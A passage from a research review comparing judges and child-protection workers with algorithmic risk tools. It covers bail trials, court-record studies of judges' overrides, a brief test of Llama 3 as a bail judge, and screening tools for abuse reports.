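No group in the trial had its bail set by the tool alone, so the researchers had to work out what would have happened if one had. They knew the tool's recommendation in every case. When it matched the judge's decision, both were right or both were wrong, so the researchers only had to compare the cases where the two differed.

In the group without advice, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 arrestees for whom the tool recommended cash bail. The court could see how they behaved. Suppose 60 of them committed a new crime. The judge gave cash bail to another 89 for whom the tool recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how many of those would have offended. Call that number x:

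| Disagreement | Judge's errors | Tool's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chose signature bond, tool cash bail (195) | 60 | 135 |
| Judge chose cash bail, tool signature bond (89) | 89 − x | x |

The tool makes 2x − 14 more errors than the judge, which means 14 fewer if x is 0 and 164 more if x is 89. The difference in their error rates therefore lies in a range about 19 percentage points wide. Ten times as many cases would not narrow this range, because the court cannot observe how defendants given cash bail would have behaved without it.

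Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by also using the group of cases in which the judge received the tool's advice. In that group, the judge gave signature bonds to all but 70 of the 613 arrestees for whom the tool recommended them, so the court saw more of the relevant outcomes. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so what happened in one limits what could have happened in the other. With these counts, the range shrinks to about 15 points. It would be narrower if the judge and the tool disagreed less.

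A range is still enough to answer some questions. In the example, the tool makes 135 false positives among the disagreements and the judge makes at most 89, so the tool makes more whatever x is. In the real results, the tool alone would also have produced substantially more false positives than the judge for all three outcomes, while the differences in false negatives were generally not significant. The tool's extra false positives are partly due to its harsher recommendations, as it recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%.

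Whether the tool was worse overall depends on how bad one of the two errors is relative to the other, as it did for missed court dates and violent crime. For new crime of any kind, the judge was clearly better only if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime.

The researchers also tested Llama 3, an open-weight language model from Meta. The prompt told the model that it was a judge in Dane County, listed 12 facts about the arrestee, and asked for a decision with reasons. Like the PSA, Llama 3 would have set cash bail needlessly far more often than the judge did, in every racial and sex group. Its overall error rate was also higher.

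This is weak evidence of what current models could do. Llama 3 is far behind them, its input didn't include the police affidavit or the lawyers' arguments, and its prompt called for cash bail if the risks were "too high" without defining the term. The test also treated the model as a replacement for the judge, so it can't show whether the model's advice would have helped the judge. But the method needs only a recommendation for each case, and the trial data are public, so a researcher could evaluate a newer model without running another trial.

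### Differences by race and sex

Showing the PSA to the judge did not significantly change the accuracy of decisions for either white or non-white arrestees. Imai and colleagues also found that it had little effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions. In their data, the judge set cash bail for 27.3% of non-white arrestees without the PSA and 26.3% with it, and for 23.4% of white arrestees without it and 25.0% with it.

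The tool alone would probably have had a larger effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that it would have produced more false positives for non-white arrestees than for white ones. The tool does not use race as an input, but it does use pending charges and past convictions, and groups can differ in how many of these they have on record. For non-white arrestees, the tool's total error was also significantly higher than the judge's for both new crime and new violent crime. The judge's overrides therefore seem to have spared some non-white arrestees unnecessary cash bail. For white arrestees, the comparison on new crime was inconclusive, so it does not show that the tool was as good as the judge.

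The gap between women and men changed more than the gap between races. Without advice, the judge set cash bail for 20.9% of women and 26.4% of men. With advice, the rates were 16.2% and 28.2%, so the gap grew from about 5 percentage points to 12. Imai and colleagues tentatively conclude that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women whatever their risk and stricter towards men it rated as risky. If so, these opposite effects partly offset each other in the average for all arrestees. But the trial included only 400 women, and the fall in their cash-bail rate could be due to chance.

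That conclusion also requires a stronger assumption than the comparison of error rates. To sort arrestees by their true risk, Imai and colleagues had to assume that their data captured everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the arrestee's behaviour. The judge sometimes heard about jobs and family ties that were not in the data, so the researchers tested how much such missing information could change their findings.

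### When to show the advice and when to follow it

A tool that makes no difference on average might still help in some cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore looked for a rule that would show the judge the PSA only where it reduces errors. For each combination of scores, they estimated how the advice changed the judge's loss, using the same calculation as for the whole sample. They then searched for the rule with the lowest total loss.

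To keep the rule for showing judges the PSA simple, the researchers required it to be either increasing or decreasing in risk. Under an increasing rule, if the judge sees the PSA for one arrestee, the judge must also see it for anyone whose scores are at least as high on all three measures. Under a decreasing rule, the judge must also see it for anyone whose scores are the same or lower on all three.

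Deciding when the judge should follow the tool is harder, because the tool's errors are known only within a range. Under the researchers' rule, the judge's decision stands unless following the tool would reduce the loss even in the worst case within that range. A court that used this rule would miss some good recommendations to protect itself against bad ones.

For new crime, both increasing rules use the PSA only in extreme cases, where the missed-court and new-arrest scores are fairly high and the violence flag is raised. Only about 300 of the 1,891 arrestees had the flag, so the judge would decide most cases without the tool. Using the rule for when to show the advice would prevent about one error per hundred cases compared with never showing it. Using the equivalent rule for when to follow the tool would prevent at least 0.4 errors per hundred cases.

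Courts should be cautious about adopting either rule. The appendix to the 2024 version of the study reports the best decreasing rules as well, and for two of the three outcomes they look much better:

| Outcome | Errors prevented per 100 cases, advice for higher scores | Errors prevented per 100 cases, advice for lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| New crime | 1.0 | 0.9 |
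| New violent crime | 0.1 | 2.3 |

A court concerned with missed court dates would thus follow nearly the opposite rule to a court that relied on the headline result on new crime. A search through many rules will also tend to find some that fit chance patterns in the 1,891 cases, so a court should test any of these rules on the later cases from the trial before relying on it.

### How far the result applies

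Because the trial had only one judge, it cannot separate the effect of the PSA from that judge's habits. The tool has little to offer an experienced judge who already weighs pending charges and missed court dates much as it does, but it might help a new judge more. More cases from the same courtroom would narrow the confidence intervals but would not show how other judges respond.

The tool is also very simple. One of Imai's 2025 lecture slides on the trial is headed "PSA is not an AI", and the nine facts the PSA uses come from records that a judge can often consult anyway. The trial is therefore weak evidence about systems that use information the judge lacks, or about chatbots that can answer questions and argue back.

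The error counts also leave out any harm that cash bail causes. Imai and colleagues mention that raising the money could strain arrestees' finances and lead some of them to offend.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related trial in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first arrests. Judges there made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing, and were much harsher than the PSA. They set cash bail where the PSA recommended release in 52.7% of all cases without the advice and 46.1% with it. Letting the tool decide would have meant far less cash bail in Utah, but more in Dane County.

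## Judging overrides from court records

Most courts have never run a trial like the one in Dane County, but many assign each case to whichever judge is on duty. If the rota is unrelated to who the defendants are, judges on similar shifts see similar people, so differences in their results come from their decisions or from chance. Economists call this quasi-random assignment and use it to study, from ordinary court records, whether judges improve on an algorithm when they override it.

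### What lenient judges reveal

In the best-known study of this kind, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used records from New York City to train an algorithm to predict which defendants would miss court. They started with the most lenient judges to get round the selective labels problem.

Suppose a lenient judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 defendants, of whom 180 miss court. A strict judge hears 1,000 similar cases and releases 700, of whom 126 miss court. The researcher takes the lenient judge's 900 releases and works out what would have happened if the algorithm had jailed the 200 with the highest risk scores. Because all 900 were released, the records show which of those 200 missed court. If 80 did, then 100 of the remaining 700 missed court. The strict judge also released 700 people, but 126 of them missed court, so the algorithm chose better than the strict judge.

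This method can simulate using the algorithm to jail people whom the lenient judge released, but it can't simulate releasing anyone she jailed, because nobody knows what they would have done if released. The simulated policy therefore keeps her first 100 detentions, including any that depended on something she noticed in the courtroom.

To estimate the citywide effect, Kleinberg and colleagues also had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, based on released defendants with similar records. In their simulations, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means missed court dates, the risk New York judges are supposed to consider.

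The judges never saw this algorithm, so the study compares judges alone with the algorithm alone. It shows how much room there was for improvement, but not how much of that improvement judges would have achieved with the algorithm's advice.

### Mistakes that no preference can explain

A judge who disagrees with an algorithm may dislike jailing people, or may know something the algorithm doesn't. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proves that without further assumptions, court records can never rule out these explanations, because any pattern of releases is consistent with some combination of preferences and private information.

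Two assumptions make a test possible. The first is that some facts, such as a record of missed court dates, matter to the judge only as evidence of risk, while others, such as race, may also affect how much she wants to jail someone. The second is that cases are assigned to judges quasi-randomly, so outcomes for similar defendants released by more lenient judges put bounds on how often jailed defendants would have missed court.

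For example, suppose a judge releases some defendants with long records, and 45% of them miss court. She also jails some defendants of the same race with short records, and evidence from other judges shows that at most 30% of them would have missed court. If she released everyone below some level of risk and jailed everyone above it, that level would have to be at least 45% to explain the releases and at most 30% to explain the detentions, which is impossible. She must therefore have misjudged the risks, regardless of how strict she is or what she saw in the courtroom.

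With this test, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York judges made systematic mistakes in predicting missed court dates between 2008 and 2013. The figure is a lower bound, so some of the other judges may have made such mistakes too. Mostly, the judges who made mistakes did not distinguish enough between defendants whose records made them very safe and those whose records made them very risky. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, attribute such mistakes to the difficulty of the task, since even experienced people are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

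According to the same analysis, if an algorithm replaced these judges' decisions only for defendants at the extremes, the results would never be worse than the judges' own and could be up to 20% better, on a cautious measure that combines missed court dates with detentions. If it replaced all their decisions, the results could be up to 25% worse, depending on the weight given to each harm. Rambachan also notes that Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the judges' decisions, which in effect assumes that all judges have the same preferences and equally good private information. The New York records therefore support a narrower use of algorithms than the 24.7% figure might suggest.

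### Each judge at her own release rate

Judges in New York never saw the algorithm in question, so the records there could not show what judges do with an algorithm's advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had been receiving risk scores since the mid-2000s. Their records cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

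The city's tool adds up points for factors such as age, past convictions and pending charges, and scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone with the top new-arrest score, about 16% of defendants. Judges jailed 12% of the defendants the tool recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

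The judges might have made these overrides only because they preferred a different level of risk from the one the tool's designers chose. Angelova and colleagues therefore set aside the tool's cutoff. For each judge, they asked what would have happened if the tool had released as many people as the judge did, starting with those who had the lowest scores.

Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of them (20%) miss court or are arrested again. If the algorithm had released the 700 defendants with the lowest risk scores, and 17% of them had missed court or been arrested again, there would have been 119 cases of misconduct. The judge's choices led to 21 more cases with the same number of people in jail. A judge who was stricter than the algorithm's designers but ranked defendants in the same order as the algorithm would have released the same 700 people, so the difference would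 have been zero.

The 17% figure is an estimate, because the judge jailed some of the 700 people whom the algorithm would release. To get it, the researchers compared how often each judge released defendants with scores that low and how many of those released committed misconduct. If judges who released 80% of this group saw misconduct from 16% of those they released, and judges who released 90% saw 16.5%, a straight line through these points reaches 17% at a release rate of 100%. In practice, many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line did not have to extend far beyond the data. Without this comparison, the researchers would have had to allow for every possible outcome for the jailed defendants, and the proportion of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

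With it, they estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while 10% did better and so achieved synergy in this report's terms. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have done by choosing at random whom to release. This figure is much less certain than the share who did worse than the algorithm, which is unlikely to be below 78%. The 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 97%.

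The finding about random choice implies that releasing every defendant would lower the city's misconduct rate, as the study concludes, but it would also raise the number of incidents. The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, and the estimated rate if everyone were released is 14.7%. The judges released 83% of defendants, which led to about 132 cases of misconduct for every 1,000 people arrested. Releasing all 1,000 would lead to about 147. Whether jailing 170 people to prevent 15 incidents is justified depends on how harmful it is to release someone who then commits misconduct, compared with jailing someone who would not have.

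The main result changes little if misconduct means only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new violent arrests, so the judges were not obviously sacrificing one aim for another. The result was also not just luck, since a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

However, the study compares judges who had the tool's advice with the tool alone, so it can't show whether the advice made their decisions better or worse. A judge whose misconduct rate is two percentage points above the tool's might have been four points above it if she had never seen the score.

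### What the better judges attend to

The judges who did well overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict performance. The only background that did was police work, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

The difference seems to lie in private information. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the facts the tool also used, then compared each group with its model. The better judges outperformed their model, so whatever else they considered must have helped. The others did worse than theirs, so they would have done better by applying their usual habits more consistently and ignoring everything else.

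A survey of 28 of the judges suggests that this information included defendants' mental health, drug and alcohol problems, and ability to pay. The better judges gave these more weight when deciding whether to require money for release, while the others gave more weight to demographics, especially race. Court records showed a similar contrast. For defendants with the same scores, the better judges were about 10 percentage points less likely to set money bail, 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol conditions, and 13 points more likely to order supervision.

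The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, usually someone another judge had released, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by about 6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed. The weaker judges' drop was largest in the second shift, at about 12 points, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study. Misconduct rates did not detectably improve as a result.

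This description of high-skill judges is uncertain for two reasons. First, the estimates for individual judges are noisy, so the researchers counted a judge as high-skill unless there was at least a 90% probability that she did worse than the algorithm. The group therefore includes some judges who probably did worse, although the group as a whole reduced misconduct by about 1.5 points. Second, the conditions these judges ordered could themselves have reduced misconduct. If drug treatment makes people more likely to come back to court, a judge who orders it will look like a good predictor even if she is no better at choosing whom to release. She would still be a valuable judge, but training others to spot risky defendants would not reproduce her results.

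New York judges were more likely to ignore release recommendations for Black defendants, according to a study that Joanna Weill of the Data Collaborative for Justice describes in Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention*. This difference doesn't show by itself whether the overrides were mistakes. In the mid-Atlantic city, where researchers could check, the judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to produce smaller racial disparities than it did among defendants who posed the same risk.

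### Virginia's judges and young offenders

Bail judges in that city may lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct, but sentencing judges also have other aims. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, uses records from Virginia to study sentencing. The state introduced risk scores in the early 2000s to help judges decide which people convicted of nonviolent felonies could safely avoid prison.

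Judges often departed from the recommendations, but the scores did influence them. Defendants with low scores received shorter sentences than before, and those with high scores received longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. Judges seemed to use the scores less over time, so an evaluation of the first year or two would have been misleading about the tool's lasting effect.

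Age explains part of the disappointing result. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges systematically treated them more leniently than those scores implied. Courts have long regarded youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young offenders less culpable. These overrides gave up some of the reduction in crime that the scores might have achieved, but spared many young defendants a harsher sentence. This mercy is a clear case of an omitted payoff, and Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier studies may have overestimated judges' prediction errors by mistaking it for a failure to see the risk.

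Virginia's experience is fairly typical. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that algorithmic advice has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that researchers still know little about when overrides help.

### Advice as protection from blame

If advice does change a judge's decision, it may have changed her estimate of the risk, or it may only have reduced the blame she would face for a mistake. A judge who releases someone on her own initiative takes all the blame if that person commits a crime, but one who followed an official recommendation can blame whoever wrote it.

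*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) gives a simple model of this. Setting money bail has a downside for the judge, because it may keep someone in jail. The expected downside of not setting it is the chance of misconduct multiplied by the damage to her reputation if misconduct occurs. If the downside of setting money bail is 2 and the reputational damage is 10, she will set it whenever the risk of misconduct is above 20%. If a recommendation to be lenient reduces the damage to 8, she will set it only when the risk is above 25%. A defendant with a 22% risk is then released without paying, although the judge's estimate of his risk has not changed.

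To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher needs courts like Kentucky's, where judges had the prediction before they received a recommendation based on it. The state's tool gave each defendant up to 24 points, and court officers told judges over the phone whether the total meant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants, and it didn't change how the tool worked. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

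The two explanations imply different results:

| | Low- and moderate-risk defendants | High-risk defendants |
|---|---|---|
| The advice only informs predictions | No change, since judges already knew the risk level | No change |
| The advice reduces blame | More releases without money bail | No change |
| What happened | Up about 15 percentage points, from 31% | Little change |

This looks like strong support for the second explanation, but the law may also have given some judges the risk level for the first time, because officers did not previously have to mention it. Albright estimated how often judges were already using the risk level by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Being on the low-risk side of that boundary raised the chance of release without money bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9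 points after it. If judges responded to the label in the same way in both periods, they were using it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 / 9.9).

Allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation itself raised the rate of lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff. Only 16% of defendants just above that cutoff avoided money bail, so this was an increase of roughly 30% to 40%. Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk and would have learned nothing from the label, but the rate of lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

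The results show convincingly that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk. They are weaker evidence that judges followed it to avoid blame, because other motives would produce the same pattern. Kentucky's recommendation came from the legislature, and some judges may have followed it because they thought elected lawmakers should set bail policy. Others may have followed it to save the effort of giving a reason. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, by McLaughlin and Spiess, models the general case, in which a recommendation becomes the default and decision-makers prefer not to depart from it, for whatever reason. Separating fear of blame from these other motives would require comparing judges who are more and less exposed to blame, for instance those who face an election soon and those who don't.

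Anecdotal evidence suggests that blame matters. Albright cites a report that New York judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for his removal over the low bail given to a man who went on to kill. Part of the criticism was that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. The case suggests that fear of blame can also push decisions towards detention when a tool rates someone as high-risk.

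Fear of blame might also explain why the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city became harsher after hearing about a violent crime. Angelova and colleagues see this as an overreaction to a vivid event. Albright suggests that such a crime could increase public scrutiny of lenient judges, who then become stricter to protect themselves. Advice about risk would help with overreaction but probably not with fear of blame.

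Whoever chooses the cutoff for a recommendation therefore has a good deal of power, even when judges remain free to ignore it. About 90% of Kentucky's defendants were at low or moderate risk, but before the law only 32% of defendants avoided money bail. A recommendation that matched existing practice would have applied to people with fewer than 4 points rather than fewer than 14. The legislature wanted judges to be more lenient, and it partly achieved this without improving the tool's predictions. An agency that sees decisions change after it introduces a recommendation should not assume its staff have learned anything about their cases.

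### Why Dane County came out differently

The results of the New York and mid-Atlantic studies mostly favour the algorithm over the judge, but in Dane County the PSA's recommendations would probably have produced more errors than the judge's own decisions. Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast.

The PSA's simplicity is unlikely to explain why its results differ from those of Kleinberg and colleagues, who used machine learning. The mid-Atlantic city's tool is also a points system, and it did better than nearly all the judges there. When Angelova and colleagues replaced it with a machine learning algorithm like that of Kleinberg and colleagues, misconduct fell by only another 0.4 percentage points. Local fit might partly explain the difference between the two points systems, because the city built its tool from its own defendants' records and updated it several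 times, while the PSA scores people in the same way everywhere.

The rule for comparing judge and algorithm probably matters more. The Dane County analysis took the PSA's recommendations as they stood, and they were considerably harsher than the judge. The other studies let the algorithm release as many people as the judges did. To see how much difference this can make, return to the judge who releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and suppose that 250 of the 1,000 would go on to misconduct if released. Suppose also that the algorithm's designers chose a strict cutoff, under which it would release only 500 people:

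| | Released | Misconduct after release | Needlessly jailed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 700 | 140 | 190 | 330 |
| Algorithm at the judge's release rate | 700 | 119 | 169 | 288 |
| Algorithm at its own cutoff | 500 | 70 | 320 | 390 |

The algorithm ranks defendants better than the judge does, so it makes fewer errors when a study compares the two at the judge's release rate. But following its recommendations, which use the algorithm's own cutoff, would lead to more errors than the judge makes. Both results are correct, and the right comparison depends on its purpose. Using the judge's release rate is right for finding out who predicts better, while using the algorithm's cutoff is more useful to a court deciding whether to adopt the recommendations as they are.

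Something similar could have happened in Dane County, where the PSA's main error was recommending cash bail unnecessarily, but it is probably not the full explanation. A tool that predicts better than the judge and also recommends cash bail more often should miss noticeably fewer future offenders, and the researchers generally found no significant difference in how many were missed. Their estimates were imprecise, though, so they could have failed to detect a real advantage.

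The judges and their working conditions also differed. The Dane County results come from a single judge, and if about one judge in ten can beat a risk tool, the trial may have included one by chance. That judge also had a police affidavit and heard from lawyers on both sides. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city had less information and usually decided from a written report before the hearing began. Their hearings took place by video and generally lasted less than five minutes, with almost never a prosecutor present and little useful information from the defence. These judges therefore had little chance to collect private information that could improve their decisions.

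The choice of outcome seems less important. New York's algorithm predicted missed court dates, while the mid-Atlantic tool also covered new arrests, but the mid-Atlantic result was similar when each outcome was analysed separately. In the Dane County trial, the PSA did not clearly outperform the judge on any of the three outcomes. The definition of a harsh decision could matter more. The mid-Atlantic analysis counted defendants who paid money bail and went home as released, while the Dane County analysis grouped together everyone given cash bail, whether or not they paid it. A judge who sets an affordable amount as a compromise would therefore look lenient in the mid-Atlantic analysis and strict in the Dane County one.

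The most plausible explanations are the comparison rule and the judge's additional information. Researchers could test the comparison rule with the trial's public data by ranking the arrestees by PSA score, choosing the cutoff that gives cash bail to the same share of people as the judge did, and recounting the errors, as a range where outcomes are missing. If the PSA then did better than the judge, its harsh recommendations would largely explain its poor showing in the trial. If it still did worse, the judge must have known something useful that the score left out.

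## Field evidence from child protection and employment services

Child protection workers, like the Dane County judge, have information that their algorithm lacks, because they read the new report about a family and the algorithm uses only records of the family's past. American agencies receive about four million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect and can't visit every family. Workers often have only minutes to decide which reports to investigate, so even a small improvement in their choices could matter.

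### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, tested an advisory system in one of Colorado's largest counties. Teams of about six social workers meet there on weekday mornings. They read each report aloud, look up the family's history and agree on whether to send an investigator. They send one for about 30% of reports.

The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. That risk is below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. Most of the tool's predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection. The tool doesn't use race or the new report.

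Workers could already look up nearly everything the tool uses. In the model by Amin and colleagues, this much overlap would make the advice useless or harmful. But a worker with a few minutes per family may never piece together a long, disorganised history, so the team can still learn something new from a summary.

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. It randomly assigned families to a group whose scores teams could see or a group whose scores were hidden, and a family stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. The main analysis covers 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Teams were free to ignore the score, but their notes mention it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

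Grimon and Mills measured the results with statewide hospital records, which the child protection agency does not produce. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries and avoidable emergency visits, into a harm index.

| Outcome | Change when teams could see the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index | Down 0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions | Down 21% | 0.068 |
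| Children in the worst 1% of the index | Down about 60% | 0.004 |

The overall chance of a hospital visit hardly changed, which suggests that families were not simply avoiding doctors. However, the headline figures make the evidence of a benefit look stronger than it is. The fall in injuries narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them, and other reasonable combinations gave p-values of up to 0.10. The most striking result, for the worst 1%, was not part of the original plan either.

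Earlier versions of the study reported a 29% fall in injuries, based on a sample of 3,431 children, while the later version uses all 4,681. The full sample includes children whose first report came late in the trial, which left little time for any later injury to appear in the records. Grimon and Mills think this makes the effect look smaller than it was. When they leave out those children, the fall in the harm index grows to 0.06 standard deviations. They still use the full sample for their main results because they had not planned the exclusion in advance. The 21% figure is therefore the better one to cite.

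The tool cost about $280,000 over two years. The study estimates that it saved $1.25 million in public spending, assuming that 20 fewer children in the worst 1% meant 20 fewer maltreated children. That estimate depends on an unplanned result, and many of the children may already have been maltreated.

### Better choices without following the score

When the teams had the tool, they did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. This seems puzzling, because high-scoring children did come to more harm. If the teams used the score, they might be expected to investigate those children more often.

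A tool can improve decisions even if a team investigates the same proportion of high-scoring children, because the team may choose better among them. Suppose 100 children score 20 and 25 of them are in serious danger. Without the tool, the team investigates 30 of the 100 and reaches 10 of the 25. With the tool, it again investigates 30 but reaches 20 of the 25.

In the trial, among children who scored 20 and whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and 0.1 above average with it. The difference is not quite significant (p = 0.07). Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of children in the families they visited with the tool in use, compared with 6% without it. The investigators did not normally see the score, so the increase probably reflects which families the teams chose to investigate.

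One possible explanation, suggested by Grimon and Mills, is that the score spared workers some of the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could think harder about the new report. With the score available, the teams' notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new" or "prior" that relate the report to the family's past. The reduction in harm was almost entirely among complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

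The score may also have worked as a reminder, in which case any number would have prompted the teams to consider the family's history. Teams in both groups looked for a score and wrote "No Score" if there wasn't one, so checking alone cannot explain the result. But the trial had no group that saw an uninformative number or a plain reminder, so it can't show how much the prediction itself contributed.

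### Comparing the teams with the algorithm alone

The trial shows augmentation, but it could not test synergy directly because no group had its investigations chosen by the algorithm alone. This was partly because state law requires an investigation for some allegations, whatever the family's history. The researchers simulated an algorithm-only policy using the families whose scores the teams did not see. They ranked the children by score and assumed that the algorithm would select the top 30% for investigation.

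The table applies their method to 1,000 imaginary children. It assumes that an investigation prevents a third of the injuries that would otherwise occur:

| Who would investigate | Children | Injuries under the workers' decisions | Injuries if the algorithm decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 120 | 30 | 30 |
| Workers only | 180 | 25 | 25 (assumed) |
| Algorithm only | 180 | 45 | 30 (estimated) |
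| Neither | 520 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 160 | 145 |

To favour the algorithm, the second row assumes that the 180 children whom only the workers investigated would have been just as safe without a visit. If teams with the tool had 135 injuries among 1,000 similar children, they would still have fewer than this estimate for the algorithm. But if investigations prevented 30 of the 45 injuries in the third row instead of 15, the algorithm's total would fall to 130, below the teams' 135.

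In the real data, teams with the tool did better than the algorithm's best case, unless an investigation lowers a child's harm index by more than about one standard deviation. That would be a very large effect, about twice the difference between children who go into foster care and those who don't. But the teams' advantage over the algorithm was too small to rule out chance. Grimon and Mills describe people and algorithms as complementary in this setting, but the evidence for augmentation is considerably stronger than the evidence for synergy.

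The simulation also tests only this algorithm, which predicts foster placement from limited records. An algorithm with better data, or one that predicted injuries directly, might do better on its own.

The researchers also considered a rule that would force teams to investigate the highest-scoring children. Such a rule might have helped teams working without the tool, because they were missing high-scoring children who later came to serious harm. But teams using the tool were already finding most of these children, so the rule would mainly have added unnecessary investigations.

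### Investigations of Black children

Without the tool, teams investigated Black children far more often than other children with similar scores. Among children with below-median scores, the gap was about 43 percentage points. With the tool, it was about 2 points. The researchers found no sign that low-scoring Black children came to more harm as a result.

This finding is based on only 170 Black children, with comparison groups as small as 23. The gap fell by about half as much, and the change was no longer statistically significant, when the researchers used their preplanned analysis or added hospital records of race. The tool probably reduced unnecessary investigations of Black children in this county, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

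The researchers also estimate that the tool more than halved the differences in harm between children in each of four groups (Black, Hispanic, female and low-income) and other children. None of these changes is statistically significant on its own. Earlier versions of the study reported that the four together were highly significant, but that result came from a problem with a statistical software command, which the researchers have since corrected.

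### When the score was wrong

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a similar tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, since August 2016. A call screener, rather than a team, makes the first decision about a report, and a supervisor reviews that decision. The tool also gives scores from 1 to 20. If the score for predicted risk of foster placement is 18 or higher, the default is to investigate, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval not to.

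A software fault in this tool created an unplanned test of automation bias. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, explain that some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes scored a family as if parts of the family's history did not exist. The researchers later calculated the score each family should have had and compared it with the one the screener saw.

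De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Had they relied entirely on the display, they would have investigated families with a displayed score of 12 equally often, whether the correct score was 12 or 19. Screeners still took the tool into account, since their decisions had changed markedly after the county introduced it.

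Screeners could hear the caller's account and search the family's records themselves, so they may have formed their own view of the risk without noticing that anything was wrong with the score. Whether or not they noticed, their access to other evidence protected some families from the fault.

Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, so the study provides little evidence about how screeners would handle wildly inaccurate advice. The fault also affected facts that screeners could look up, and an error in something they couldn't check would probably be much harder to catch. A "correct" score here is only what the tool would have displayed without the fault, and it may still have been a poor guide to whether the child was in danger.

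### Racial disparities in Allegheny County

The Colorado trial included few Black children, but about half of the reports in Allegheny County involve at least one. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from before and after the county introduced its tool:

| Gap between reports involving Black and White children | Before the tool (percentage points) | Change (percentage points) |
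|---|---|---|
| Investigated, all reports | 10.9 | −3.3 |
| Investigated, reports with similar details and scores | 6.4 | −3.1 |
| Child removed from home within three months | 3.7 | −1.9 |

The change was largest among reports with scores of 18 to 20, where the gap in investigations fell by 6 points, or about two-thirds. Investigation is the default for most of these reports. In those cases the screener sees no number, only a notice that the high-risk rule applies, so the default probably did more to narrow the gap than the information in the score.

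An agency could narrow the gap by neglecting some children in danger, so Rittenhouse and colleagues counted missed cases, meaning reports that screeners closed but where a child entered foster care within six months. These fell by 22% for White children and 11% for Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also fell, by 18% for both groups. The tool mainly increased investigations of the highest-scoring families, so the gap seems to have narrowed partly because screeners caught more high-risk cases among White families.

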